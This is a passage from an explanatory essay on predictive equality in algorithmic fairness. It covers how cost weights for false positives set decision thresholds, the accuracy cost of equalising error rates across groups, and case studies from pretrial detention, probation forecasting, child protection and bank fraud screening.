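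Face matching in criminal investigations is a clearer case, since a wrong match makes an innocent person a suspect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* lists misidentification as a known person among the uses for equal false positive rates, provided there is an agreed ground truth and most of the harm comes from false positives. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend predictive equality for dismissals too, because a false positive means a good employee loses their job. Elsewhere in the same survey, though, they recommend predictive parity for dismissals, because firing the wrong person is worse than failing to fire every underperformer. That argument shows that false positives matter most, but not whether to divide them by the number of good employees, as predictive equality does, or by the number of people fired, as predictive parity does.

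### Hard cases

Many flags only start an inquiry. In the Aequitas paper's housing example, a flag leads to an inspection, which is classified as punitive because of the fines and repair costs that can follow. But those fall on owners with violations, who are true positives. An owner whose building is in order only has to put up with the inspection. How much a false positive matters therefore depends on what happens to innocent people during the inquiry. A wrongful flag can leave someone unable to pay rent if a welfare office stops payments while it investigates, but the person may never notice if the office only checks a database.

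A flag can also both help and burden the person flagged. One model in the Aequitas paper identifies police officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public, and the department offers them training or counselling. Saleiro and colleagues compared both false discovery rates and missed cases among officers, even though the intervention sounds assistive. That seems sensible, because an officer may well see compulsory counselling as a mark against them.

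A prediction of reoffending is not punitive in itself either. Rodolfa and colleagues built a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office that picked the 150 people most likely to have a new case or jail booking within six months. Staff would prepare a social services plan for each of them, as an alternative to ordinary prosecution. The office would use the plan only if the person came back, so a false positive would waste some staff time but change nothing for the person. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore looked at false negatives, the people the model missed. They describe the benefit to the people selected as an assumption that needs regular testing, and acknowledge that the wrong agency could misuse the system.

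Which COMPAS error rate matters depends on how the score is used. If judges detain people on the basis of the flags, black defendants have the grievance, because their false positive rate is higher. If the county used the same flags to offer drug treatment, the grievance would belong to white defendants, who have the higher false negative rate. Equalising false positive rates would then be perverse because, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out, it would mean raising the threshold for black defendants and giving the benefit to fewer of them. A fairness auditor therefore has to examine a particular use of a score, and has to look at both error rates when one flag triggers both detention and services.

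The hardest cases are those in which a false negative hurts someone other than the person judged, as in child protection. Makhlouf and colleagues say in one place that wrongly flagging a child as at risk does less damage than missing one who is. In another, they list child maltreatment among the cases where false positives matter more, because a flag can put a child in foster care. Both positions are reasonable, and much depends on whether the flag leads to a visit or a removal. The punitive and assistive labels don't help here, because the tree has no question about third parties.

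Pretrial detention raises the same problem, because the people harmed by a missed case are future victims. When a lower threshold for group B equalises the false positive rates, the system misses a larger share of the dangerous people in group A than in group B. If most offenders harm members of their own group, group A's victims get less protection. An auditor who applies predictive equality to such decisions should at least publish the false negative rates alongside the false positive rates. The choice of cost weights, which set how many misses count as much as one wrongful detention, is a separate question.

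### Later guidance and its critics

Newer guidance has mostly extended the Aequitas rule without making it more specific. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies it to language models that make decisions about people, and recommends checking both false positive rates and false discovery rates when the decision is punitive. In its table, Oracle lists those two measures under punitive uses, along with statistical parity and equalized odds, and warns that the choice "cannot be fully automated".

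The word "positive" can easily mislead. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates early-warning systems that direct support to struggling students, and it defines a positive as a student predicted to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the system overlooks, which the paper treats as the more insidious error. If "positive" meant flagged for support, the same mistake would be a false negative. A 2026 University of Washington lesson explains predictive equality with college admissions, where a false positive benefits the applicant, and leaves students to work out when the criterion is appropriate. Anyone who equalizes false positive rates without checking whom those errors hurt may compare the wrong error.

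Critics object that users of a decision tree must still make the difficult judgment when they answer its questions. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) examines a similar tree by Ruf and Detyniecki, in which one set of answers leads to demographic parity and another to predictive equality. It finds such trees useful, but argues that users need a substantive account of fairness to answer the questions and to judge whether the tree itself is right. Black, Naidu and colleagues, in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, complain that work on bias is often reduced to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric. Two of them, Rayid Ghani and Kit Rodolfa, also worked on Aequitas.

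Their own experience in criminal justice supports the complaint. The Aequitas paper audits what appears to be the Los Angeles model, though it doesn't name the city. Following the assistive branch, it compares false omission rates, the share of unflagged people who are truly positive. It reports 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and counts the difference as bias in the model. Two years later, Rodolfa and colleagues rejected that measure for Los Angeles. With only 150 places for more than 415,000 people, the false omission rate is almost identical to the base rate. About 4.4% of everyone had a new case or booking, and flagging the top 150 lowers the figure among the rest by less than 0.03 percentage points. The audit therefore mostly measured the difference between the groups' base rates.

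## How do cost weights turn equal false positive rates into a trade-off with accuracy?

After choosing to compare false positive rates, someone still has to set the threshold. Raising it reduces wrongful flags but misses more cases, so they must decide how many missed cases are as bad as one wrongful flag. That number is the cost weight, w. A w of 3 means one wrongful flag is as bad as three missed cases. However w is chosen, simple arithmetic then gives the best threshold and the accuracy lost by requiring equal false positive rates.

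### The threshold that follows from w

Suppose a person's risk is r, meaning that a share r of people like them are truly positive. If the system flags the person, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost is w(1 − r). If it doesn't flag them, it misses a true case with probability r, so the expected cost is r. Flagging costs no more than not flagging when

w(1 − r) ≤ r, which rearranges to r ≥ w / (1 + w).

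A weight of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a weight of 3 gives 75%. The 25% detention threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel used on the Broward data corresponds to a weight of one third, so a wrongful detention counts as one third as bad as a missed case.

The formula does not include the person's group, so someone at 60% risk has the same expected costs in group A as in group B. The rule with the lowest total cost therefore uses one threshold for everyone.

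This assumes that errors cost the same whoever they affect. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general threshold that also counts the benefits of correct decisions, and they list several situations in which a single threshold may not be best. For example, a decision-maker may dislike uncertainty or have too few resources to act on every case that merits it. Costs may also differ between people. If detaining a black defendant did more social harm than detaining a white one, w would be higher for black defendants, and minimising cost would require a higher threshold for them even if equal error rates were not a goal.

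### The same rule as a utility

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reach the same threshold by counting benefits. They define the "immediate utility" of a detention rule d as

u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)].

The first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes the rule prevents, and the second to the number of people it detains. The constant c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. Writing r(X) for the risk of someone with attributes X, the utility becomes E[d(X)(r(X) − c)]. Detaining a person therefore increases utility exactly when their risk is above c, which makes c the threshold:

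c = w / (1 + w), or equivalently w = c / (1 − c).

For a population of N people, the two ways of counting are linked by

w × FP + FN = number of truly positive people − (1 + w) × N × u.

The number of truly positive people is fixed, so the rule that minimises cost also maximises utility.

It is easy to confuse w with c. The constant c applies to every detention, including that of someone who would have committed a crime, whereas w applies only to wrongful ones. If a violent crime does twice as much harm as a detention, c is 0.5 and the threshold is 50%. Detaining a dangerous person then prevents a harm of 1 but causes a harm of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. A wrongful detention loses the same amount, so w is 1. An official who set w to 0.5 because a crime is twice as bad as a detention would get a threshold of 33% and detain many more people. That threshold would be right only if detaining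 dangerous people caused no harm.

### Why equal rates require separate thresholds

Many rules satisfy predictive equality, including rules that detain people by lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best of these rules gives each group its own risk threshold and detains everyone above it.

The proof starts with any rule that has equal false positive rates but does not use thresholds. In at least one group, such a rule must detain some people while releasing others who are riskier. Swapping some of these people improves the rule without changing the group's false positive rate. Suppose the rule detains ten people at 20% risk, eight of whom are innocent, and releases at least twenty at 60% risk. The court can release the ten and detain twenty of the riskier people instead. Eight of those twenty are also innocent, so the false positive rate stays the same, but the court now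 detains twelve dangerous people instead of two.

The new rule detains ten more people, all of them dangerous. In general, when two rules have the same false positive rates, the one that detains more people has higher utility, because the additional detainees are all true positives. Exchanges like this remain possible until the rule detains only the riskiest people in each group, which makes it a threshold rule.

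Each group's threshold must then produce the common false positive rate. Because the groups' risks are distributed differently, their thresholds will almost always differ. The same argument applies if the law or the agency only requires the rates to be within some distance of each other, because the exchange doesn't change any group's rate.

The proof assumes that risk varies smoothly, with no large set of people at exactly the same risk. But in groups A and B, hundreds of people share a risk of 40%, so a threshold has to include all of them or none. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that the best rule in a broader setting still uses a threshold for each group, but may need a lottery among the people exactly at the threshold.

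### Two different weights

One might expect a higher w to make false positive rates more equal, since it makes wrongful flags more expensive. But w only moves the common threshold. In the example of groups A and B, the best single-threshold rule changes with w as follows:

| w | Whom the system flags | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
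| 0.11 to 0.67 | The 60% and 40% bands | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | The 60% band | 20% | 1.5% | 18.5 points |
| Above 1.5 | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

As w rises, the system flags fewer people in both groups, but their false positive rates match only when it flags everybody or nobody. Between the two middle rows, the gap between the rates falls from 50 percentage points to 18.5, while their ratio rises from 3.5 to 13.5. So an agency that cares a great deal about not flagging innocent people can still have a very unequal system.

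To equalise the rates, the agency has to value equality separately. It can limit the gap, or it can charge a price for it, the fairness weight λ. The quantity to minimise is then

w × FP + FN + λ × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates in percentage points. The weight w says how bad it is to flag an innocent person, whichever group they are in. The weight λ says how bad it is for the risk of a wrongful flag to be unequal.

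Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, developed the general theory of such trade-offs. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), has one parameter for the relative cost of the two errors and another, λ, for fairness. They worked out the cases of demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the latter becomes predictive equality if "positive" and "negative" are swapped. They also showed that the accuracy lost to fairness depends on how strongly the outcome and group membership are correlated in the data. If the attributes that predict crime don't predict race, a fairness requirement reduces accuracy little or not at all. In the invented example, the outcome and group membership are strongly correlated, since 300 of the 330 people above the 50% threshold belong to group A.

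In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) keep the two choices separate in a similar way. They propose minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. This isn't predictive equality, which concerns false positive rates, but they point out that the method forces an agency to state how it values each error.

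### What equality costs in the example

Suppose first that w is 1, so the total cost is the number of wrong decisions. The table compares the best single-threshold rule with two ways of making the false positive rates equal.

| Rule | False positives | Missed cases | Cost at w = 1 | Accuracy | Cost at w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the 60% band in both groups | 132 | 392 | 524 | 73.8% | 550.4 |
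| Also flag group B's 40% band | 282 | 292 | 574 | 71.3% | 630.4 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 590 | 590 | 70.5% | 590 |

At w = 1, the option with the lower weighted cost is to flag group B's middle band as well, which makes both false positive rates 20%. The system then wrongly flags 150 more people and correctly flags 100 more, all in group B, so it makes 50 more errors and accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points. Nobody in group A is better off, because the rates become equal only by raising the risk to innocent members of group B.

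At w = 1.2, the threshold for everyone would be 54.5%, which still means flagging only the top band. But flagging group B's middle band now has a higher cost than flagging nobody. A small change in w has therefore switched which way of equalizing false positive rates has the lower cost, without changing the best single-threshold rule.

The agency can also reach trade-offs that fall between these rules by flagging some people at random. If it wants a gap of at most 10 points at w = 1, it can flag 115 randomly chosen people from the 250 in group B's middle band. Group B's false positive rate rises to 10%, and the total is 547 errors. Removing each percentage point of the gap adds 2.7 errors, so complete equality is worthwhile once λ exceeds about 2.7. Below that, the agency does better not to reduce the gap at all.

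That figure applies to a population of 2,000. In a population ten times as large, one percentage point represents ten times as many innocent people, so λ would have to be 27 to reflect the same attitude. A fairness weight copied from another study means little unless you know the size of the population it was meant for.

At w = 1.2 a lottery also does better than flagging nobody. The system can flag group B's top band and about 22 of the 300 people in group A's top band, which makes both false positive rates 1.5% at a total cost of 583.7. With lotteries allowed, the cheapest way to reach equality depends on w:

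| w | Gap under the best single threshold | Cheapest way to remove it | Added cost | Added cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 points | Stop flagging group A's 40% band | 50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 18.5 points | Start flagging group B's 40% band | 50 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 18.5 points | Stop flagging most of group A's 60% band | 33.3 | 1.8 |

The effect of requiring predictive equality therefore depends on which rule the system would have used without it. At w = 0.5, the requirement spares 300 innocent people in group A but also leaves 200 true positives in that group unflagged. At w = 1, it spares nobody and flags 150 more innocent people in group B. The resulting rule is the same in both cases and flags group A's top band and group B's top two bands.

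At w = 0.5, the single threshold with the lowest weighted cost is less accurate than flagging nobody. It makes 674 errors, for an accuracy of 66.3%, but it misses only 92 cases instead of 590, and each wrongful flag counts half as much as a missed case. An agency that reports the accuracy lost to fairness is implicitly assuming that w is 1, which few people would accept for decisions about jail or fraud checks.

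### How a fairness weight changes what an error costs

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give an explicit formula for the best group thresholds under predictive equality. It amounts to giving each group its own cost weight. One more wrongful flag in group A, where the false positive rate is higher, widens the gap, so it costs more than w. One more in group B narrows the gap, so it costs less:

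w for group A = w + 100λ / (innocent people in group A)

w for group B = w − 100λ / (innocent people in group B).

The usual formula then gives each group's threshold. With w = 1 and λ = 2.7, a wrongful flag counts as much as 1.45 missed cases in group A and 0.67 in group B, so the thresholds are 59% and 40%. Group B's middle band just meets its threshold, and the system still flags group A's top band.

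An innocent person in group B thus counts for less than half as much as one in group A. A defender of predictive equality can say that the extra weight compensates innocent people in group A, who would otherwise be more likely to be wrongly flagged. A critic can object that the system flags a member of group B at 40% risk but not a member of group A at the same risk. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing λ means choosing between these two concerns.

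Zeng and colleagues also proved that each further point of reduction in the gap adds at least as much weighted error as the one before, and generally more. The system adds the least by first changing decisions for people near the common threshold, for whom flagging and not flagging have almost the same expected weighted error. After that, it has to flag people at clearly lower risk or release people at clearly higher risk. In the example, the increase stays at 2.7 errors per point only because everyone whose treatment changes has the same 40% risk. In real data, the first few points of reduction usually add much less error than the last few, which is a practical argument for accepting a small gap.

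### The estimate for Broward County

Jails and investigation teams can often handle only a fixed number of people, so equalizing the false positive rates means flagging more people in one group and fewer in the other. If the system for groups A and B must flag 330 people, as it does with the single 50% threshold, the best rule with equal false positive rates flags about 168 people in group A and 162 in group B, which makes both rates 11.2%. The number of innocent people flagged falls from 120 to 67 in group A and rises from 12 to 91 in group B. Missed cases across both groups rise from 392 to 418 (6.7%).

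Corbett-Davies and colleagues did this kind of exercise with real records from Broward County. They used 3,377 black and white defendants whose records showed whether police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on all the available features except race, and it predicted slightly better than the COMPAS scores. Then they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, each time using 70% to build the rule and the other 30% to test it.

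A single threshold detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to be arrested for a violent crime, and 14% of the white ones. Requiring equal false positive rates increased estimated violent crime among released defendants by 7%. Of the people detained under the equal-rate rule, 14% were low risk, meaning that the single threshold would have released them. That is roughly 140 of the 1,000 or so detainees in a population of 3,377. Because the number of detainees was fixed, the rule released about 140 higher-risk defendants instead.

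Two other fairness requirements also raised violent crime. Detaining the same share of each race raised it by 9%, and requiring equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions raised it by 4%.

The 7% figure is good evidence that the trade-off can be substantial, but it applies to one county, one model and a detention rate of 30%. The invented example shows how much the trade-off can change with the threshold, so a court that detained 10% or 50% of defendants might see a quite different figure. The increase is measured against violent crime by released defendants in the sample, not all violent crime in the county. It is also the increase from closing the gap in false positive rates completely. If each point of the gap closed adds at least as much crime as the point before, halving the gap should have added at most half as much.

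The outcome data are also imperfect because they record arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that uneven policing distorts the record less for violent offences, and cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence was consistent with victims' reports. Two years of arrests are also a rough guide to what pretrial detention prevents, since it can prevent crimes only until the trial. The sample leaves out defendants who were neither free for two years nor arrested for violence, and nobody knows what they would have done.

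The utility function treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly, although jailing the only carer of small children does more damage than jailing someone without dependants. It also ignores long-term effects, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it "immediate". If detention made people more likely to offend later, for example, the real cost of each wrongful detention would be higher than c.

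The baseline in the experiment is an ideal single-threshold rule, not the decisions that judges in Broward County made. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how an equal-rate rule would change crime from its current level. If judges often detained low-risk people and released high-risk ones, a well-designed rule with equal false positive rates could be both safer and more equal than existing practice.

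Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest reducing the burden on innocent defendants without separate thresholds, by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community. The first two can reduce the number of innocent people in jail, and supervision makes each mistake less harmful, but none of these options guarantees equal false positive rates.

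### Work on the frontier in 2026

Rules like those in the example form a *Pareto frontier* if no other rule does better on cost or equality without doing worse on the other. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, even when designers may use any method, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each group separately. This holds for a wide range of fairness measures, including gaps in false positive rates. Earlier proofs mostly covered exact equality, but this one covers every degree of partial equality and several other ideas of justice, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

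The frontier depends on the groups' risk distributions and on the chosen costs and fairness measure, and it is the same whether engineers adjust the training data, the training process or the final decisions. An auditor therefore needs only an estimate of how risk is distributed within each group to locate it, much as the three-band table was enough for groups A and B. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a frontier from data by varying λ, and allows error costs to differ between groups. An agency could then check whether its system is on the frontier before concluding that more equality would have to reduce accuracy.

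Wilms and Heitz tested this on American census data about income, comparing their frontier with the results of an existing training method that doesn't use the protected attribute when making decisions. Their own rules did better on both accuracy and equality. When they reconstructed how the trained model made decisions, they found that it had learned to approximate two group thresholds using other features. The test measured fairness by the gap in selection rates, and a single case can't show that all such methods behave this way. But it suggests that removing group membership from a model's inputs may only hide the separate thresholds, which could matter to a court deciding whether such thresholds are lawful.

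They also found that some fairness measures lead to perverse rules. In a synthetic example, a positive decision helps people who are truly positive and harms those who are not, as a drug with severe side effects might. Fairness here means equal average benefit across groups. Over most of the frontier, the best rule gave positive decisions to the members of one group who were least likely to benefit. Predictive equality avoids this problem because the best rule that satisfies it always flags the riskiest members of each group. The theorem handles only one fairness measure at a time, though, so it doesn't cover equalized odds. It also assumes that a decision has the same effect on everyone in a group who has the same outcome.

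Smola and Smola derive a related frontier for systems that try to remove information about group membership from the data before any model uses it. The larger the difference between the groups' base rates, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same predictive power. However, removing this information is a much stronger requirement than equal false positive rates.

A rule on the frontier between total cost and equality can still leave one group worse off without reducing errors in the other. With w at 1, the single-threshold rule makes 340 errors in group A and 184 in group B. Equalising the false positive rates at the lowest total cost leaves group A at 340 and raises group B to 234. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem in trained models. On three samples of employment data, adding a fairness penalty to a standard model moved it well away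 from the best achievable combinations of losses for men and women. That penalty was for a different kind of unfairness, but an agency that uses λ to close a gap in false positive rates should also check each group's errors before and after.

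## How much should a false positive count, and who decides?

Any threshold t implies a cost weight, w = t / (1 − t), even if nobody discussed the number. A 25% detention threshold, for example, treats three wrongful detentions as no worse than one missed offender. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating his ratio as a cost weight gives w = 10 and a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

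Blackstone was writing about punishment after a trial, at a time when many crimes carried the death penalty, so his ratio need not apply to a blocked bank account or a few nights in jail. It does express a common view that harming an innocent person is the worse mistake in a punitive decision. But some organisations that have given the two kinds of error numerical weights have counted misses more heavily.

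### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its clients would face a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe how they obtained a weight from several conversations with officials. The officials said that missing a future murderer was very serious. False positives did not trouble them much, because the main loss was the cost of extra services, and those services might be a good idea anyway. When pushed for a number, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false positive, which makes w 0.1 and the threshold 9.1%.

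The weight probably had a large effect on the forecasts. The researchers built the model from the records of 30,000 people, of whom 322 (1.1%) faced such a charge. A standard regression, apparently with an ordinary 50% cutoff, flagged two people, one of them wrongly. The final model, tuned to the ten-to-one ratio, flagged 1,901 people, 137 of them correctly. It also used a different method, but almost any model with a 50% cutoff will flag very few people when the base rate is 1%. Smaller changes in the weight mattered less. Berk and colleagues tried ratios from 7 to 1 up to 12 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 12.5% and 7.7%, and the officials had no misgivings about the results.

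The model probably didn't apply the weight the officials had given, though. The researchers adjusted it until it made roughly ten false positives for every miss, and ended up with 1,764 false positives and 185 misses. A ratio of error counts doesn't measure how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If a miss is as bad as ten false positives, flagging a group of people is justified only when at least one in 11 of them is truly positive. In the flagged group, one in 14 was.

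| | False positives | Missed cases | Cost at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1,764 | 185 | 361 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 322 | 322 |

The officials treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false positive. By that weighting, flagging nobody would have been better than using the model. The two would have been equal only if a miss were as bad as nearly 13 false positives. Even at ten to one, flagging only the riskiest people might have been worthwhile. The records may also understate the model's success. Fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some of the 1,764 people counted as false positives may have been flagged correctly.

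The officials' preference contradicts the usual rule for punitive decisions less than it seems to, because a flag in Philadelphia was partly assistive: it led to closer supervision and more services, not to prison. A tool that Berk worked on for domestic violence cases is a clearer exception. It informs a judge's decision about whether to release someone after arrest, so a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. PhillyVoice reports that the tool was deliberately designed to make false positives more likely than misses, in order to avoid releasing dangerous people. Its predictions that someone would reoffend were much less accurate than its predictions that someone would not.

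Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, treat the weight on false positives as a policy decision for the people who will use the forecasts or answer for them. They point out that if those people don't choose a weight, the algorithm will still contain one, possibly one that nobody would defend. For example, a model trained only to make as few errors as possible has a w of 1.

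Officials, however, have personal reasons to fear misses. The Pennsylvania Gazette recounts the case of Michael Eric Ballard, who killed four people after the authorities underestimated how dangerous he was. Such cases put pressure on officials to err in the other direction. In an interview on UVA Law's podcast (*Common Law S4 Ep 7*), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson explains that judges may face bad press or even lose their jobs if someone they release commits a serious crime. They face no similar risk for jailing a harmless person, because nobody learns what that person would have done. When officials decide how much weight a false positive gets against a miss, they may therefore be factoring in the risk to their own jobs and reputations.

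### Comparing jail with crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, also a law professor, try to find a weight that does not depend on officials. American constitutional law allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but it doesn't specify how to compare the two. Stevenson and Mayson derive two requirements from the case law. Detention must prevent more harm than it causes. And because the law forbids punishment before trial, a court may not discount the harm to the detainee.

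They then ran an online survey. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. Next they chose between the two, for example a month in jail or a burglary, and the survey adjusted the jail term based on their answer. Finally they said how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime. The questions were about the respondents themselves because, as Stevenson says in the interview, people asked about a stranger in jail tend to assume he did something bad and care less about his suffering.

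| Crime | Equally bad time in jail (median answer) | Crimes a month in jail must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

These answers imply a very high threshold. The threshold equals c, the number of prevented crimes that would offset the harm of one detention. If the crime is a serious assault and the detention lasts a month, c is 1 and the threshold is 100%. Jailing someone who is certain to commit one assault that month would prevent only as much harm as it caused, and no finite w could describe the preference. Shorter detention lowers the threshold. The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, which Mayson and Stevenson wrote for a general audience, suggests that a two-week detention might be justified for a person with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, since two such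 detentions add up to a month in jail and prevent one assault on average.

Existing tools identify nobody close to that risk. In one study of COMPAS, police arrested only 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month. Jailing 200 of them for a month would prevent five violent crimes but, by the median answer, do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Arrests miss some crimes, but even if police made an arrest for only one violent crime in four, the monthly risk would be about 10%. Comparing thresholds also requires attention to the time frame. A 25% risk spread evenly over two years is about 1.2% a month, so jailing someone for a month at that risk prevents very little.

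The median answers were similar across race, gender and class. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers hardly differed from everyone else's. This is some evidence that people weren't imagining jail to be worse than it is. The survey measures only the harm to the person directly affected, leaving out a neighbourhood's fear of crime and a family's loss of a parent to jail. Stevenson and Mayson expect both crime and jail to cause such wider harms and doubt that including them would change the main result, which seems plausible given a gap of 40 to 1.

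The more serious disagreement is about whether a defendant's suffering should count in full. To justify jailing the 2.5% group for a month, a court would have to count a detainee's harm at one fortieth of the survey's value. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts apply such a discount without saying so, because they see defendants as guilty or because defendants are disproportionately poor, black and brown. They concede that some discount may be right when there is credible evidence that the defendant has threatened a particular person. But a general discount for probable guilt is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

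### A cap as a hidden weight

Banks often limit the false positive rate instead of choosing a weight, w, for false positives. As Pombal and colleagues explained, the usual 5% limit on blocked account applications is meant to avoid losing customers. In *FiFAR*, a fraud detection research dataset, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) note that such a limit implicitly sets the relative weight of the two errors. Their model reached a 5% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.051. If its scores are accurate probabilities, w is 0.051 / 0.949, or about 0.054, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 19 legitimate customers turned away.

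The bank may not have chosen that number deliberately, and the number can change even if the bank's priorities don't. Suppose fraud doubles, but fraudulent and legitimate applications each look the same as before. The bank still refuses 5% of legitimate applicants, but an application at the cutoff now has twice the odds of being fraudulent. The implied w rises to about 0.11, so one missed fraud now counts the same as only nine wrongful refusals. An agency that wants to keep w constant should fix the threshold on a calibrated score and let the false positive rate vary.

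The cap also reflects the bank's losses, not the applicant's. The bank loses some future business when it refuses a customer. The applicant may end up without an account or access to credit, as Alves and colleagues point out, but the calculation includes that loss only if it also hurts the bank. A regulator who counted it would presumably choose a higher w and a lower cap.

An overall cap also doesn't determine how wrongful refusals are divided among groups. If a fifth of legitimate applicants were 50 or older, the bank could wrongly refuse 13% of them and 3% of the rest and still meet the 5% limit. Models trained on this data do tend to raise more false alarms about older applicants.

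### Should everyone have the same weight?

A single w ignores differences in how much detention hurts different people. In *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (2017), law professor Crystal Yang says the weight given to lost freedom may depend on whether the defendant would have been locked up anyway. Days in jail may count towards a later prison sentence, but a defendant whose case is dismissed would have served no time without pretrial detention.

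Adjusting the weight for each person would be more accurate in principle, but it could produce troubling results. Yang includes lost earnings among the costs of detention. If courts counted those earnings in full, a well-paid defendant would have a higher w than an unemployed one and could stay free at a higher risk. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, by Stevenson, Mayson, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, asks which differences between people should count but doesn't settle the question. In a similar survey about prison sentences, Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Taken literally, that would justify a higher threshold for detaining women. A more modest approach would be to keep one weight for everyone and let the court hear about circumstances such as dependants or a medical condition case by case.

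For groups, Berk proposes *cost ratio parity*, which Berk and Kuchibhotla define as the same relative cost of false positives and false negatives in every group. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) calculate the cost ratio by dividing one error count by the other. This test differs from requiring one w, and hence one threshold, for every group, although the definition sounds like that requirement. The paper's invented example has 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, and "positive" means failing on parole.

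| | Women | Men | Men after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Misses per false positive | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Before the adjustment, both error rates are equal and the cost ratio is not, purely because more of the men fail on parole. The adjustment equalises the ratio and leaves predictive equality intact, but the false negative rates then differ. In general,

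FP / FN = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [FNR × p],

so when base rates differ, groups with equal error rates cannot also have equal ratios of error counts, unless one kind of error never occurs.

Counting errors in this way has the same infra-marginality problem as false positive rates, so it can also make it look as if there is a double standard where there is none. In groups A and B, the single 50% threshold applies a w of 1 to everyone, yet the system makes 1.8 misses per false positive in group A and 14 in group B. The ratio also differs between groups in the COMPAS data, where the same cutoff produces 1.5 false positives per miss for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants.

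### Asking the public

Researchers have recently surveyed members of the public about the trade-off. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a nationally representative survey in Finland, which aimed to estimate what false positive rate Finns consider justifiable in software that screens air passengers and other travellers crossing EU borders. Each respondent read about a group of flagged passengers whom officers then checked by hand. The group contained up to four real suspects, such as people with outstanding arrest warrants, and between one and 30 innocent travellers. Artificial passport photos made both kinds of passenger look like real people.

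The vignettes vary the mix of people among those flagged, so the answers bear most directly on the false discovery rate. They can still be used to estimate roughly how people weigh a false alarm against a miss. Someone who would accept at most 15 false alarms to catch one suspect considers a false alarm about one fifteenth as bad as a miss. That weight would apply to a brief check by an officer and could not be used to justify a night in a cell.

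*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) sets out a survey of about 2,200 British adults on one of the hard cases, in which a miss hurts a third party. Respondents imagine that, for every 100 children referred, social workers wrongly close the cases of ten at-risk children and wrongly investigate ten safe ones. They then choose six times between two tools that reduce each error by zero to ten children and also differ in how open they are to scrutiny. If people value sparing six safe children an investigation as much as catching two more children at risk, w is one third.

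This design has an advantage over asking officials for a ratio, because respondents see both errors as numbers of children and never have to name a weight. But people may choose differently when the choice is real, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges. Both surveys also sample the general public, most of whom will never be wrongly flagged. Further surveys could compare their answers with those of families and travellers who have been investigated, as Stevenson and Mayson did with people who had experience of jail.

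## How is a model made to meet the criterion, and what has that cost?

An agency that wants equal false positive rates can set separate thresholds for each group after training, build a constraint into the training, or train many models in the ordinary way and choose a fairer one. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, have tested the last two methods on applications to open bank accounts.

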